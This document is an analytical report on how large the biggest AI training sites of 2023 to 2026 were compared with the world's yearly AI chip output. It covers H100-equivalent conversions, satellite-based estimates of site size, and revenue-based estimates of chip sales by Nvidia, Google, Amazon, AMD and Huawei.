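# The largest AI training clusters of 2023–2026 as a share of yearly AI chip output

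## What is compared, and how the share is calculated

Companies train large AI models on specialized chips, installing tens or hundreds of thousands of them in a single location. A handful of designers supply several million of these chips a year, and the largest location holds a few percent of a year's supply. Calculating that share, and determining whether it rose, fell or stayed level between 2023 and 2026, takes some care because the newest chips have about eight times the rated speed of those from 2020, and because months can pass between a chip's sale and its first use.

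### Chips, sites, clusters and fleets

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Most of the public figures on these chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of chip sales and data centers. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* gives as leading examples Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (named for the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia sells its GPUs on the open market, while the TPU and Trainium are custom chips, or ASICs, designed by or for one company.

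News reports use the word "cluster" for several different things. A site is one data center campus. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and run AI hardware. The definition does not require a network between the buildings. A cluster is a narrower category, a group of accelerators networked tightly enough for all of them to work on one training job. One site may therefore hold one cluster or several.

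A training run is the single computation that produces a model. It may use a whole cluster or a small part of one, and occasionally it uses chips at more than one campus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models this way. Pilz and colleagues considered defining a cluster as the machines in one building, on one campus, within a fixed distance of a few miles, or in any set that could train a large model together. The last definition is closest to what one wants to know, but they chose the campus because public reports almost never describe the network.

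The same difficulty is why this report measures sites rather than clusters, since satellite images show buildings but not cables. Epoch AI warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, because its owner may not use it as one cluster even if a network joins all the servers. A site's size therefore limits the size of any cluster inside it, but not the size of a training run, which can also use other sites.

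A fleet is all the accelerators that one company owns or rents, at all sites. Amazon owns the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, and the AI developer Anthropic uses it, so the same chips belong to both companies' fleets, and adding the two fleets together would count them twice. To avoid this double counting, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the computing power a developer uses from the computing power it owns.

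### The H100-equivalent

A count of chips is a poor measure of a site, since a hundred thousand old chips may do less than forty thousand new ones. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI picked because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion uses each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, 8 bits being a low-precision number format that the major AI labs now use widely:

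H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's rating without "sparsity", a way of skipping zeros. Nvidia's data sheet gives a figure twice as high, which includes the speedup from sparsity, but as far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs do not use it.

Epoch AI lists quarterly sales both in units and in H100e, and dividing one by the other gives the rate for each chip:

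| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 317,000 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 148,000 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 | 43,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 40,000 |

Nvidia sells most B200 chips inside large systems under the name GB200, where each chip is rated 10 percent higher than a standalone B200, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data. The table uses the higher rating of 2.5, while a standalone chip is rated at about 2.3. Strictly, one GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, but industry sources that write "50,000 GB200" usually mean 50,000 chips, so reading the figure as a number of modules usually doubles the site's chip count.

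H100e compares chips by their rated computing speed, which leaves out memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory against the H100's 80 GB, yet each counts as one H100e. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but Pilz and colleagues note that it performs about as well on some inference work (running a finished model for its users) because its memory is fast. They also note that a site with slow links between its chips wastes part of their speed in training, though the owner can usually fix this for 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. AMD's MI300X has a higher rating than the H100 but, according to an assessment they cite, is less useful for large-scale training because its software is weaker.

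A power rating also doesn't measure how heavily the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw on average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

These gaps are growing worldwide. A November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e totals badly understate the growth in agentic inference capacity.

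A flaw in the unit distorts a ratio less than it distorts a total. If a site held the same mix of chips as the world's sales, the flaw would inflate or shrink both sides equally and cancel out. The flaw remains when the mixes differ, such as when a site full of Trainium2 chips is compared with a market that consists mostly of Nvidia chips.

### How to size a site from outside

A few owners disclose what they have installed. xAI (now part of SpaceX, and called "SpaceXAI" in some sources) has published chip types and counts for its two Colossus sites in Memphis, so calculating the total there takes one multiplication. Most other sites require an estimate, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database describes how its researchers make one.

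The researchers use a building's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the machines inside can draw, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. They count the cooling units, and the fans on each unit, in high-resolution satellite images. They then estimate the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, using a statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Dividing that capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies, gives the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment. Permits provide a check, because backup generators need an air quality permit in most places and the application often states their capacity.

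To convert power into a number of chips, the researchers usually have to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. Servers draw more power per chip than the chip's own rating, because they also contain other processors, memory and network equipment. For Nvidia's GB200 systems the total is 1.74 times the rating, and Epoch AI applies the same factor to servers from other designers.

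A building with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 48,000 B200s, because each is rated at 1,200 watts but needs about 2,090 watts in all. Those chips provide 121,000 H100e. The same building could run 115,000 Trainium2 chips, rated at 500 watts each, but they would provide only 77,000 H100e. A wrong guess about the chip type can therefore cause a larger error than miscounting a row of fans. For the same reason, a site with more power can have less computing power. New Carlisle has more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 megawatts against 824), but fewer H100e (818,000 against 1,019,000).

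At a Google data center in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same number. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another. They caught the error because the result was absurd, but they might miss a smaller one. The model can't be used for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans, so estimates for those have to rely on company statements and other evidence.

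Overall, Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. It looks more closely at sites that have held the record for size, and expects their true computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80 percent of the time, and their true opening date within three months. For all other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. Epoch AI also thinks its list of record holders since August 2024 is probably missing at least one site, most likely a large one outside the United States.

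### The share of output and its timing rule

With both sides in the same unit, the share is a division:

share of output = H100e at the site ÷ H100e of all AI accelerators sold worldwide in four consecutive quarters, the last being the quarter in which the site reached that size

The share divides all the computing power installed at a site on a given day by the computing power the industry sold over a year. Suppose a site opened two years ago with 60,000 H100e and added 40,000 this year. It counts as 100,000, although only the 40,000 added this year can have come from this year's sales. A share of 4 percent therefore does not mean that 4 percent of the computing power sold that year went to the site, and a share could in principle exceed 100 percent. For a site that fills up within a few months, the share is close to the fraction of that year's sales that went to the site.

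A site's chips could also be measured as a share of all the AI chips in the world. That share is lower, but not very different while growth is fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the stock at the end of the year had been added during it. A site with 3 percent of the year's output therefore held about 2 percent of the total stock. Yearly output is the more useful comparison for a builder, who has to buy from what is on sale now.

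Since sales grow so quickly, though, "a year" has to mean the same thing every time. The computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI reports, and it grew faster still in 2023. Imagine a site of 100,000 H100e that opens in the last days of September 2024. Set against Epoch AI's quarterly sales, its share comes out in three ways:

| Sales counted | World output in that period | Share |
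|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2024 | 5.3 million H100e | 1.9% |
| Four quarters ending at the opening (October 2023 to September 2024) | 3.9 million H100e | 2.5% |
| The same window one quarter earlier (July 2023 to June 2024) | 3.0 million H100e | 3.4% |

The site has not changed, and the highest share is nearly twice the lowest. (These are January 2026 estimates, with no AMD, Amazon or Huawei chips before 2024, so the two lower rows run slightly high. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a revision in March 2026 cut the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. They make up only some 6 percent of the 2024 total, so the example survives.)

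The calendar year is the worst of the three. It includes chips that Nvidia and the others sold between October and December, which cannot have been in the building in September. It also treats sites unequally, because the denominator includes almost a whole year of future sales for a site that opens in January and almost none for one that opens in late December.

Choosing between the other two windows is harder. The sales figures count chips on delivery, and Epoch AI assumes that installation takes one quarter, which favors the earlier window. But some owners install much faster than others, so the definition above uses the four quarters that end with the opening, which requires no guess about the delay. While output grows 2.5-fold a year, moving the window back by one quarter raises every share by about a quarter of its value, so 4 percent becomes 5. Trends over time hardly change, provided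 that growth stays steady and the same window is used for every site.

By the same arithmetic, an error of three months either way in the opening date changes the share by a factor of about 1.26, almost as much as the factor of 1.3 that Epoch AI allows for error in the size of a record site. The uncertainty in size alone means that a calculated share of 3 percent could easily be 2.3 or 3.9 percent. Uncertainty about the date and the sales figures widens that range.

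### Why the share matters

The largest site's growth is the growth of world chip output multiplied by the growth of the site's share. If output rises 2.5-fold in a year and the largest site triples, its share must grow by a fifth. A share of 4 percent would reach 10 percent after five such years. A site can grow faster than chip production only while its share rises, and each rise leaves a smaller share for other buyers or the owner's other sites.

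## How much AI chip capacity is sold each year

The industry sold about 1.3 million H100e of AI accelerators in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024 and 13 million in 2025. These totals are estimates, because most suppliers publish revenue rather than chip numbers, and some don't report accelerator revenue separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced a dataset in January 2026 that estimates chip numbers from earnings reports, company statements, press coverage and analysts' estimates, using a separate method for each supplier. The accuracy of the totals depends mostly on the Nvidia estimate, because Nvidia supplied more than 60 percent of the computing power in every year of the data.

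### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its data center revenue into Compute, which consists almost entirely of accelerators and the servers around them, and Networking, the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI starts its estimate from Compute revenue, which was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next fiscal year, and $111.0 billion in the three quarters to October 2025. It then subtracts between 1 and 5 percent for software and cloud rental, which Nvidia also counts as Compute.

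Then they divide each quarter's revenue among the chip models. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives share many details on earnings calls. For example, they said that Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of Compute revenue in the quarter after. The weaker chips that Nvidia made for China accounted for about 15 percent of sales while US export rules allowed them.

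The last step is to divide the revenue from each chip model by its price. Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300, an upgraded B200 that Nvidia began selling in mid-2025. A simulation draws prices from these ranges many times to produce a middle estimate and an interval around it.

For example, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue would buy about 297,000 B200s at about $37,000 each, or 750,000 H100e. Nvidia's quarter ran from late October 2024 to 26 January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that sales were even across the quarter, so about 70 percent of the chips, or some 210,000, would have been sold in 2024. Epoch AI lists 201,000 B200s for the last quarter of 2024, slightly fewer, as expected after the deduction for software and cloud.

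The average price per chip is the weakest part of this estimate. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the bare chip and others are the price of a complete server divided by the number of chips in it. Nvidia sells both, and outsiders can only estimate the proportions. If the true average price were 10 percent lower than assumed, Nvidia would have sold 11 percent more chips for the same revenue.

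### A check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October of that year, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

Epoch AI's Hopper estimate is partly fitted to Huang's number, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug alone would have pushed the Hopper count above Huang's, so Epoch also raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the count almost unchanged.

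Huang said Nvidia had earned $100 billion from the 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to them. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips. Either Huang rounded heavily, or some of the $126 billion came from servers, software, less powerful chips or another chip generation.

The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent below Huang's figure, and rounding can't explain the gap. Huang's slide showed 6 million GPUs, counting the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell separately, as Nvidia does. Counted the same way, the model's estimate is 5.1 million. The assumed prices may be too high, or some of the revenue assigned to Hopper may have come from Blackwell.

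The two errors partly offset each other when the counts are converted to computing power. Huang's counts come to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, or 8 percent less. If Huang's numbers are right, Epoch AI somewhat underestimates world output, and every site's share is a little lower than calculated.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs and buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that does the detailed engineering and orders production. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year and said 65 to 70 percent of it came from custom chips. Epoch AI subtracts about $1 billion that Meta paid and estimates that TPUs accounted for $7 billion to $7.5 billion. Similar reasoning gives about $12 billion for 2025.

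Only Google and Broadcom know what Google pays Broadcom per chip, so the researchers estimate it by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the manufacturing cost of each TPU model (silicon, memory, packaging and power parts). They put that margin at 50 to 65 percent in recent years. At a 60 percent margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The estimated prices are far below Nvidia's. A TPU v6e, with 93 percent of the H100's rated speed, costs Google about $4,100.

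A supplier's share of spending can be very different from its share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, Google paid about $3.6 billion for its TPUs, while buyers spent $39 billion on Nvidia's chips. Google spent about an eleventh as much as Nvidia's buyers and got a third as much computing power.

The TPU estimate also depends heavily on which TPU models Broadcom was making each quarter. In January 2026, after talking to experts, the researchers revised the estimate to assume that production moved to new models faster. According to Epoch AI, these revisions raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but their computing power by 36 percent.

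Epoch AI considers its estimate for Amazon's chips the least certain in *AI Chip Sales*. In March 2026 it made a large cut to its first Trainium2 count, which was based mainly on the size of the data centers Amazon had built for Anthropic. The new count is based on Amazon's statement in February that 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch AI now assigns roughly 300,000 of them to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half.

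Amazon's output of other chips is even less certain. Estimates for 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, though each has about 30 percent of a Trainium2's rated speed. Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, for lack of information.

AMD reports combined revenue for its AI chips and ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI relies on two company statements to separate them. AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and first passed $1 billion in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI fills in the other quarters by interpolation and from comments on earnings calls. It estimates that AI chips fell from about half of AMD's data center revenue in late 2024 to about 30 percent by mid-2025, when export controls and weak demand for one chip model held back sales.

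The researchers combine analysts' estimates to get about 450,000 Huawei Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, or 180,000 and 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department put the 2025 figure at 200,000 chips, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Even if Huawei made just 200,000 chips in total that year, the estimated world total would fall by only about 3 percent.

### Output by year and by supplier

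The table adds up the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026, in millions of H100e.

| Supplier | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.27 | 1.10 | 3.32 | 5.97 |
| Google | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 1.86 |
| Amazon | no data | no data | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| AMD | no data | no data | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Huawei | no data | no data | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.28 | 1.29 | 5.31 | 9.66 |

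The January figures are incomplete for the last quarter of 2025, but a later estimate fills the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. Subtracting the sales of 2022 to 2024, with the lower Trainium2 count, leaves about 13.3 million for 2025. (The number of chips behind this total also happens to be about 20 million, according to Epoch AI, because weak older chips and strong newer ones average out to roughly one H100 each.)

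With the figures for Amazon's chips corrected, Nvidia supplied about 65 percent of the computing power sold in the first nine months of 2025, Google 20 percent, Amazon 6 percent, AMD 5 percent and Huawei 4 percent. Google's share had grown the most since 2024, when it was 14 percent, and AMD's had halved.

The 2022 column is too low to use as a full-year total because it leaves out January for Nvidia, the first ten months for Google, and the other three suppliers.

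The gaps in 2023 matter more because the first large H100 clusters date from then. In Epoch AI's own table, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together supplied 25 percent of the computing power in the first quarter of 2024, or about 22 percent after the Trainium2 correction. These figures don't support Epoch AI's reason for considering the gaps minor, which is that the missing suppliers made less than 10 percent of all chips in early 2024.

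That percentage can't be applied directly to 2023, because over half of it came from AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, and Amazon's Trainium2, launched in 2024. Without those two chips, the missing suppliers account for 13 percent of the quarter's total. If they had the same share in 2023, the true total for that year was about 1.5 million H100e rather than 1.3 million, and a site's share of it was about an eighth lower than the table implies.

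Gaps in the data also exaggerate growth. The recorded total rose 4.1-fold from 2023 to 2024, but the combined output of Nvidia and Google, the only two suppliers with data for both years, rose 3.1-fold. From 2024 to 2025, the recorded total grew about 2.6-fold.

These figures help explain why Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. Its January release fitted one trend to all quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year. Its later estimate, the 2.5-fold rate used earlier, covers only the period since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew roughly sixfold during 2023, as the H100 went into mass production and demand surged after ChatGPT's release, so a trend that includes that year is a poor guide to later growth.

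### Totals for any four quarters

Each site's share is its capacity divided by the total sold in the four quarters ending when it reached that size. For most sites, those quarters don't match a calendar year. Figures below are in millions of H100e. The last column uses the lower count of Trainium2 sales instead of the January estimate, assuming sales were spread evenly within 2024 and within each half of 2025.

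| Quarter | Sold in the quarter | Sold in the four quarters to date | The same, with fewer Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Q1 2023 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Q2 2023 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Q3 2023 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Q1 2024 | 0.92 | 2.10 | 2.06 |
| Q2 2024 | 1.12 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 | 3.94 | 3.84 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | 5.31 | 5.17 |
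| Q1 2025 | 2.72 | 7.10 | 6.87 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | 9.03 | 8.69 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | 11.56 | 11.09 |

Correcting the Trainium2 count lowers the totals by at most about 4 percent, too little to change any conclusion about a site. It also brings the table into line with Epoch AI's later work. With the lower count, sales since 2022 add up to 12.2 million H100e by June 2025 and 16.0 million by September. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported about 12 million and 16 million for those dates.

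### More chips, then better chips

Output in H100e can grow because suppliers sell more chips or because each chip is faster. Nvidia's output grew first in one of these ways and then in the other, as third-quarter figures from successive years show. The figures through 2025 come from the January table, and Epoch AI published the 2026 figure for Google's TPUs in November 2026.

| Supplier and quarter | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
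|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Q3 2023 | 400,000 | 0.34 million | 0.86 |
| Nvidia, Q3 2024 | 1,066,000 | 0.83 million | 0.78 |
| Nvidia, Q3 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2.37 million | 2.30 |
| Google, Q3 2023 | 260,000 | 0.05 million | 0.20 |
| Google, Q3 2024 | 559,000 | 0.18 million | 0.33 |
| Google, Q3 2025 | 781,000 | 0.80 million | 1.02 |
| Google, Q3 2026 | about 800,000 | about 2 million | 2.5 |

Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips in 2024 as in 2023, though the average chip was slightly less powerful. In 2025 it sold 3 percent fewer chips, but their computing power nearly tripled as Blackwell replaced Hopper.

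Part of that jump came from the disappearance of the H20, the slow chip for China, which fell from a quarter of Nvidia's unit sales in the third quarter of 2024 to under 2 percent a year later. Excluding the H20, Nvidia sold 28 percent more chips, and they were on average 2.3 times as fast, so faster chips still account for most of the growth.

Google's growth followed a similar course, somewhat later. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 the number of TPUs hardly changed, but their computing power rose 2.5-fold. (The 2026 estimate covers TPUs shipped by Broadcom, and may rest on a later version of the model than the earlier rows.)

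A site with 100,000 H100s was therefore a much smaller share of the market in late 2025 than a year earlier, even though Nvidia sold about the same number of chips in both periods.

New chip generations also make growth uneven. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may just be a lull between generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 fiscal quarter.

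### Output in 2026

Broadcom shipped about 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter of 2026 and double that in the third. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models.

Broadcom's accounts make an increase of this size plausible. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, compared with about $20 billion in all of fiscal 2025. If custom chips still made up about two thirds of AI chip revenue, they brought in about $11 billion that quarter. At Epoch AI's price of around $12,000 per TPU v7, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion of this, leaving a modest amount from Broadcom's other customers.

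However, that remainder is getting harder to estimate. In the same quarter, Broadcom began shipping a new TPU, the 8i, and the first chip of OpenAI's own design, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. With more customers and chip models included, Broadcom's total is a less reliable guide to how many TPUs Google received.

The revenue method gives a rough figure for Nvidia's sales in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports data center revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter that ended in April, including $14.8 billion from networking, which leaves $60.4 billion for Compute. Deducting 3 percent for software and cloud, and assuming a price of about $43,000 per B300, gives 1.4 million chips, or 3.4 million H100e. This is twice the 1.7 million H100e Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2025. If Nvidia charged more per chip in 2026, the true figure is lower.

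World totals for 2026 have to be extrapolated. If the 2025 total of 13.3 million H100e kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 17 million for the four quarters to March 2026, 21 million for those to June and 26 million for those to September. Starting from the last quarter of 2025 instead gives about 24 million for the four quarters to September, and multiplying the total for the four quarters to September 2025 by 2.5 gives 28 million. The choice of starting point alone can therefore shift the September total by almost a tenth in either direction.

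### From sale to operation

Chips may not start running until months after they are sold. Epoch AI aims to count chips when they are ready to install, but the evidence isn't always from that stage. Nvidia may record revenue when it sells to a server maker, before the data center's owner has received anything. Amazon's word "landed" could mean delivered or already running, though its remark that customers had taken up all the capacity suggests the chips were running. The delay between being counted and starting to run is therefore probably longer for Nvidia's chips in these data than for Amazon's.

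The best direct evidence of the lag between a chip's sale and its use comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and as "within weeks" by late that year. These figures cover only the time from delivery to the first rental income, so they exclude any time the chips spend at a server maker. In estimating OpenAI's computing power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI starts using chips several months after Nvidia sells them.

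Because sales are growing so fast, even a short delay between selling chips and running them leaves a lot of computing power idle. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running by then if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. The difference of 4 million H100e is three-fourths of the industry's 2024 sales.

For a single site, one can allow for the delay between the sale of the chips and the site's opening by using an earlier row of the table of four-quarter totals. A site that opened in June 2025 would normally be compared with 9.0 million H100e. If its owner needed one quarter to install the chips, the better comparison is 7.1 million, and if the owner needed two quarters, it is 5.3 million. The share of a 200,000 H100e site would be 2.2, 2.8 or 3.8 percent, respectively. CoreWeave's experience suggests using 2.2 or 2.8 percent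 for an owner in a hurry, unless the chips spent a long time with a server maker.

### How large the errors could be

Epoch AI gives 90 percent confidence intervals for most of its estimates, and the upper bound is usually about twice the lower bound. The intervals are wider for new chips with little evidence behind them. For example, the interval for the TPU v7 in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips. The interval for Nvidia's B300 in the same quarter is proportionally much narrower, from 461,000 to 638,000.

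World totals are more certain than most of the figures they combine, because the largest supplier has the narrowest intervals. If the true figures for the third quarter of 2025 were all at the bottom of their intervals, or all at the top, the total would be 3.2 million or 4.7 million H100e instead of 3.9 million, an error of about 20 percent either way. This calculation keeps Amazon at its January figure because it has no interval. Independent errors would partly cancel, so the total would be off by less. But some errors are shared across chips and quarters, such as a wrong assumption about how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers.

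The intervals also don't account for the chips Epoch AI leaves out, which it believes provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. These include Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta alone has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI has added one smaller supplier since January, the Chinese company Cambricon, whose 110,000 chips from 2025 are equivalent to only 29,000 H100e.

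## The starting point: clusters of about 25,000 chips in 2022 and 2023

Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI in West Des Moines, Iowa, that probably held 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, about 2 or 3 percent of a year's output. The biggest clusters that companies announced in 2023 had about as many chips, but these were H100s, each three times as fast as an A100. A cluster of 25,000 H100s at the end of 2023 was about 2 percent of that year's output. Both shares are rough because Microsoft and Google did not publish the size of their largest sites.

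### The cluster behind GPT-4

Microsoft has confirmed that the Iowa machine exists, but not how many chips it had. Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* ranks it among the largest supercomputers in the world and says such systems played a major part in developing GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Glenn Lockwood, who collects Microsoft's public statements about its supercomputers, found little else about the machine that trained GPT-4. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that the company had delivered the machine in 2022. He compared its size to an orca's and the size of its predecessor, which had 10,000 older Nvidia chips, to a shark's.

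The chip counts come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Four months after GPT-4's release, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) described how OpenAI had built the model, based on unnamed sources. In a later article, SemiAnalysis said the training run had used about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) put the Iowa cluster at about 25,000 A100s, in two halls of one building with about 19 megawatts of power. Both numbers can be right, since a training run may use only part of a cluster. But the 2025 article connects the Iowa site with GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think OpenAI likely trained GPT-4 there too.

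A few rough checks support a number in this range. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, or about 700 including its share of the server's power, so 19 megawatts would run about 27,000 of them. The analysts may have worked out one figure from the other, in which case the agreement means little. The training run took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, according to SemiAnalysis. To do that in 95 days, 20,000 A100s would have to run at 42 percent of their peak speed, and 25,000 at 33 percent. Both rates are plausible, so the length of the run doesn't show which count is more accurate. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reported only that Microsoft had used tens of thousands of A100s.

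The chips may have turned up in October 2026, when a seller offered 19,200 A100s on eBay. The servers contained a network card specific to Microsoft's cloud, and Lockwood suggests they came from Iowa because the seller's warehouse is in neighboring Minnesota. If he is right, the machine had at least 19,200 chips.

At 0.315 H100e each, 25,000 A100s come to about 7,900 H100e. (OpenAI trained GPT-4 in a 16-bit format, but the A100 is also about a third as fast as the H100 at 16 bits.) Epoch AI recorded sales of 283,000 H100e in 2022, so a cluster of 25,000 A100s equals 2.8 percent of that year's sales. A cluster of 20,000 equals 2.2 percent.

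But the 2022 total is too low. If Nvidia's missing January was like February and March, and Google bought TPUs all year at its November and December rate, the total rises to about 375,000 H100e and the larger cluster's share falls to 2.1 percent. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei also supplied 13 percent of the true total, the share falls further, to 1.8 percent.

Another error may make the share too low. Microsoft delivered the machine sometime in 2022, so the four quarters ending with its completion probably reach back into 2021, before Epoch AI's figures begin. A shift of a few months may not matter much, because Nvidia's output rose only from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to 77,000 in the fourth. If output in the correct period was a fifth below the recorded total for 2022, the share was 3.5 percent. With 20,000 chips and the most complete estimate of output, it was 1.5 percent.

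The machine was small by later standards. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do around 70 training runs of this size in the time GPT-4 took.

### The first H100 clusters

Nvidia sold 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth. In mid-2023, Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, announced that it was working with CoreWeave and Nvidia to build the largest AI cluster in the world, with 22,000 H100s.

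The cluster was far from complete at that point. Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (27 June 2023) gave its size as just over 3,500 H100s. Those chips had completed a standard training test in 11 minutes, so they were working together. Inflection planned to expand the cluster greatly over the next few months. In March 2024, though, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its 70 employees, and the South China Morning Post reported that the company was trying to offload some of its computing capacity. It is unclear whether the cluster ever held 22,000 chips.

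The share of output that Inflection's cluster represented would have depended heavily on when it was finished. It would have been 2.6 percent of AI chip output over four quarters if finished by September 2023, 1.7 percent by December, and 1.1 percent by March 2024.

Inflection's plan also gives a clue to how many chips GPT-4 was trained on. Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* quotes co-founder Mustafa Suleyman as saying that the cluster would have about three times the computing power used for an earlier training run. If he meant GPT-4, that run used about 23,000 A100s, which is between the two SemiAnalysis figures.

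Microsoft's Eagle is the best-documented cluster of 2023 because Microsoft ran a public benchmark on it. In November, Eagle ranked third in the Top500 list of supercomputers, with 14,400 H100s. Lockwood reports that Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, later called this a "tiny fraction" of a machine Microsoft was still building for OpenAI's next models.

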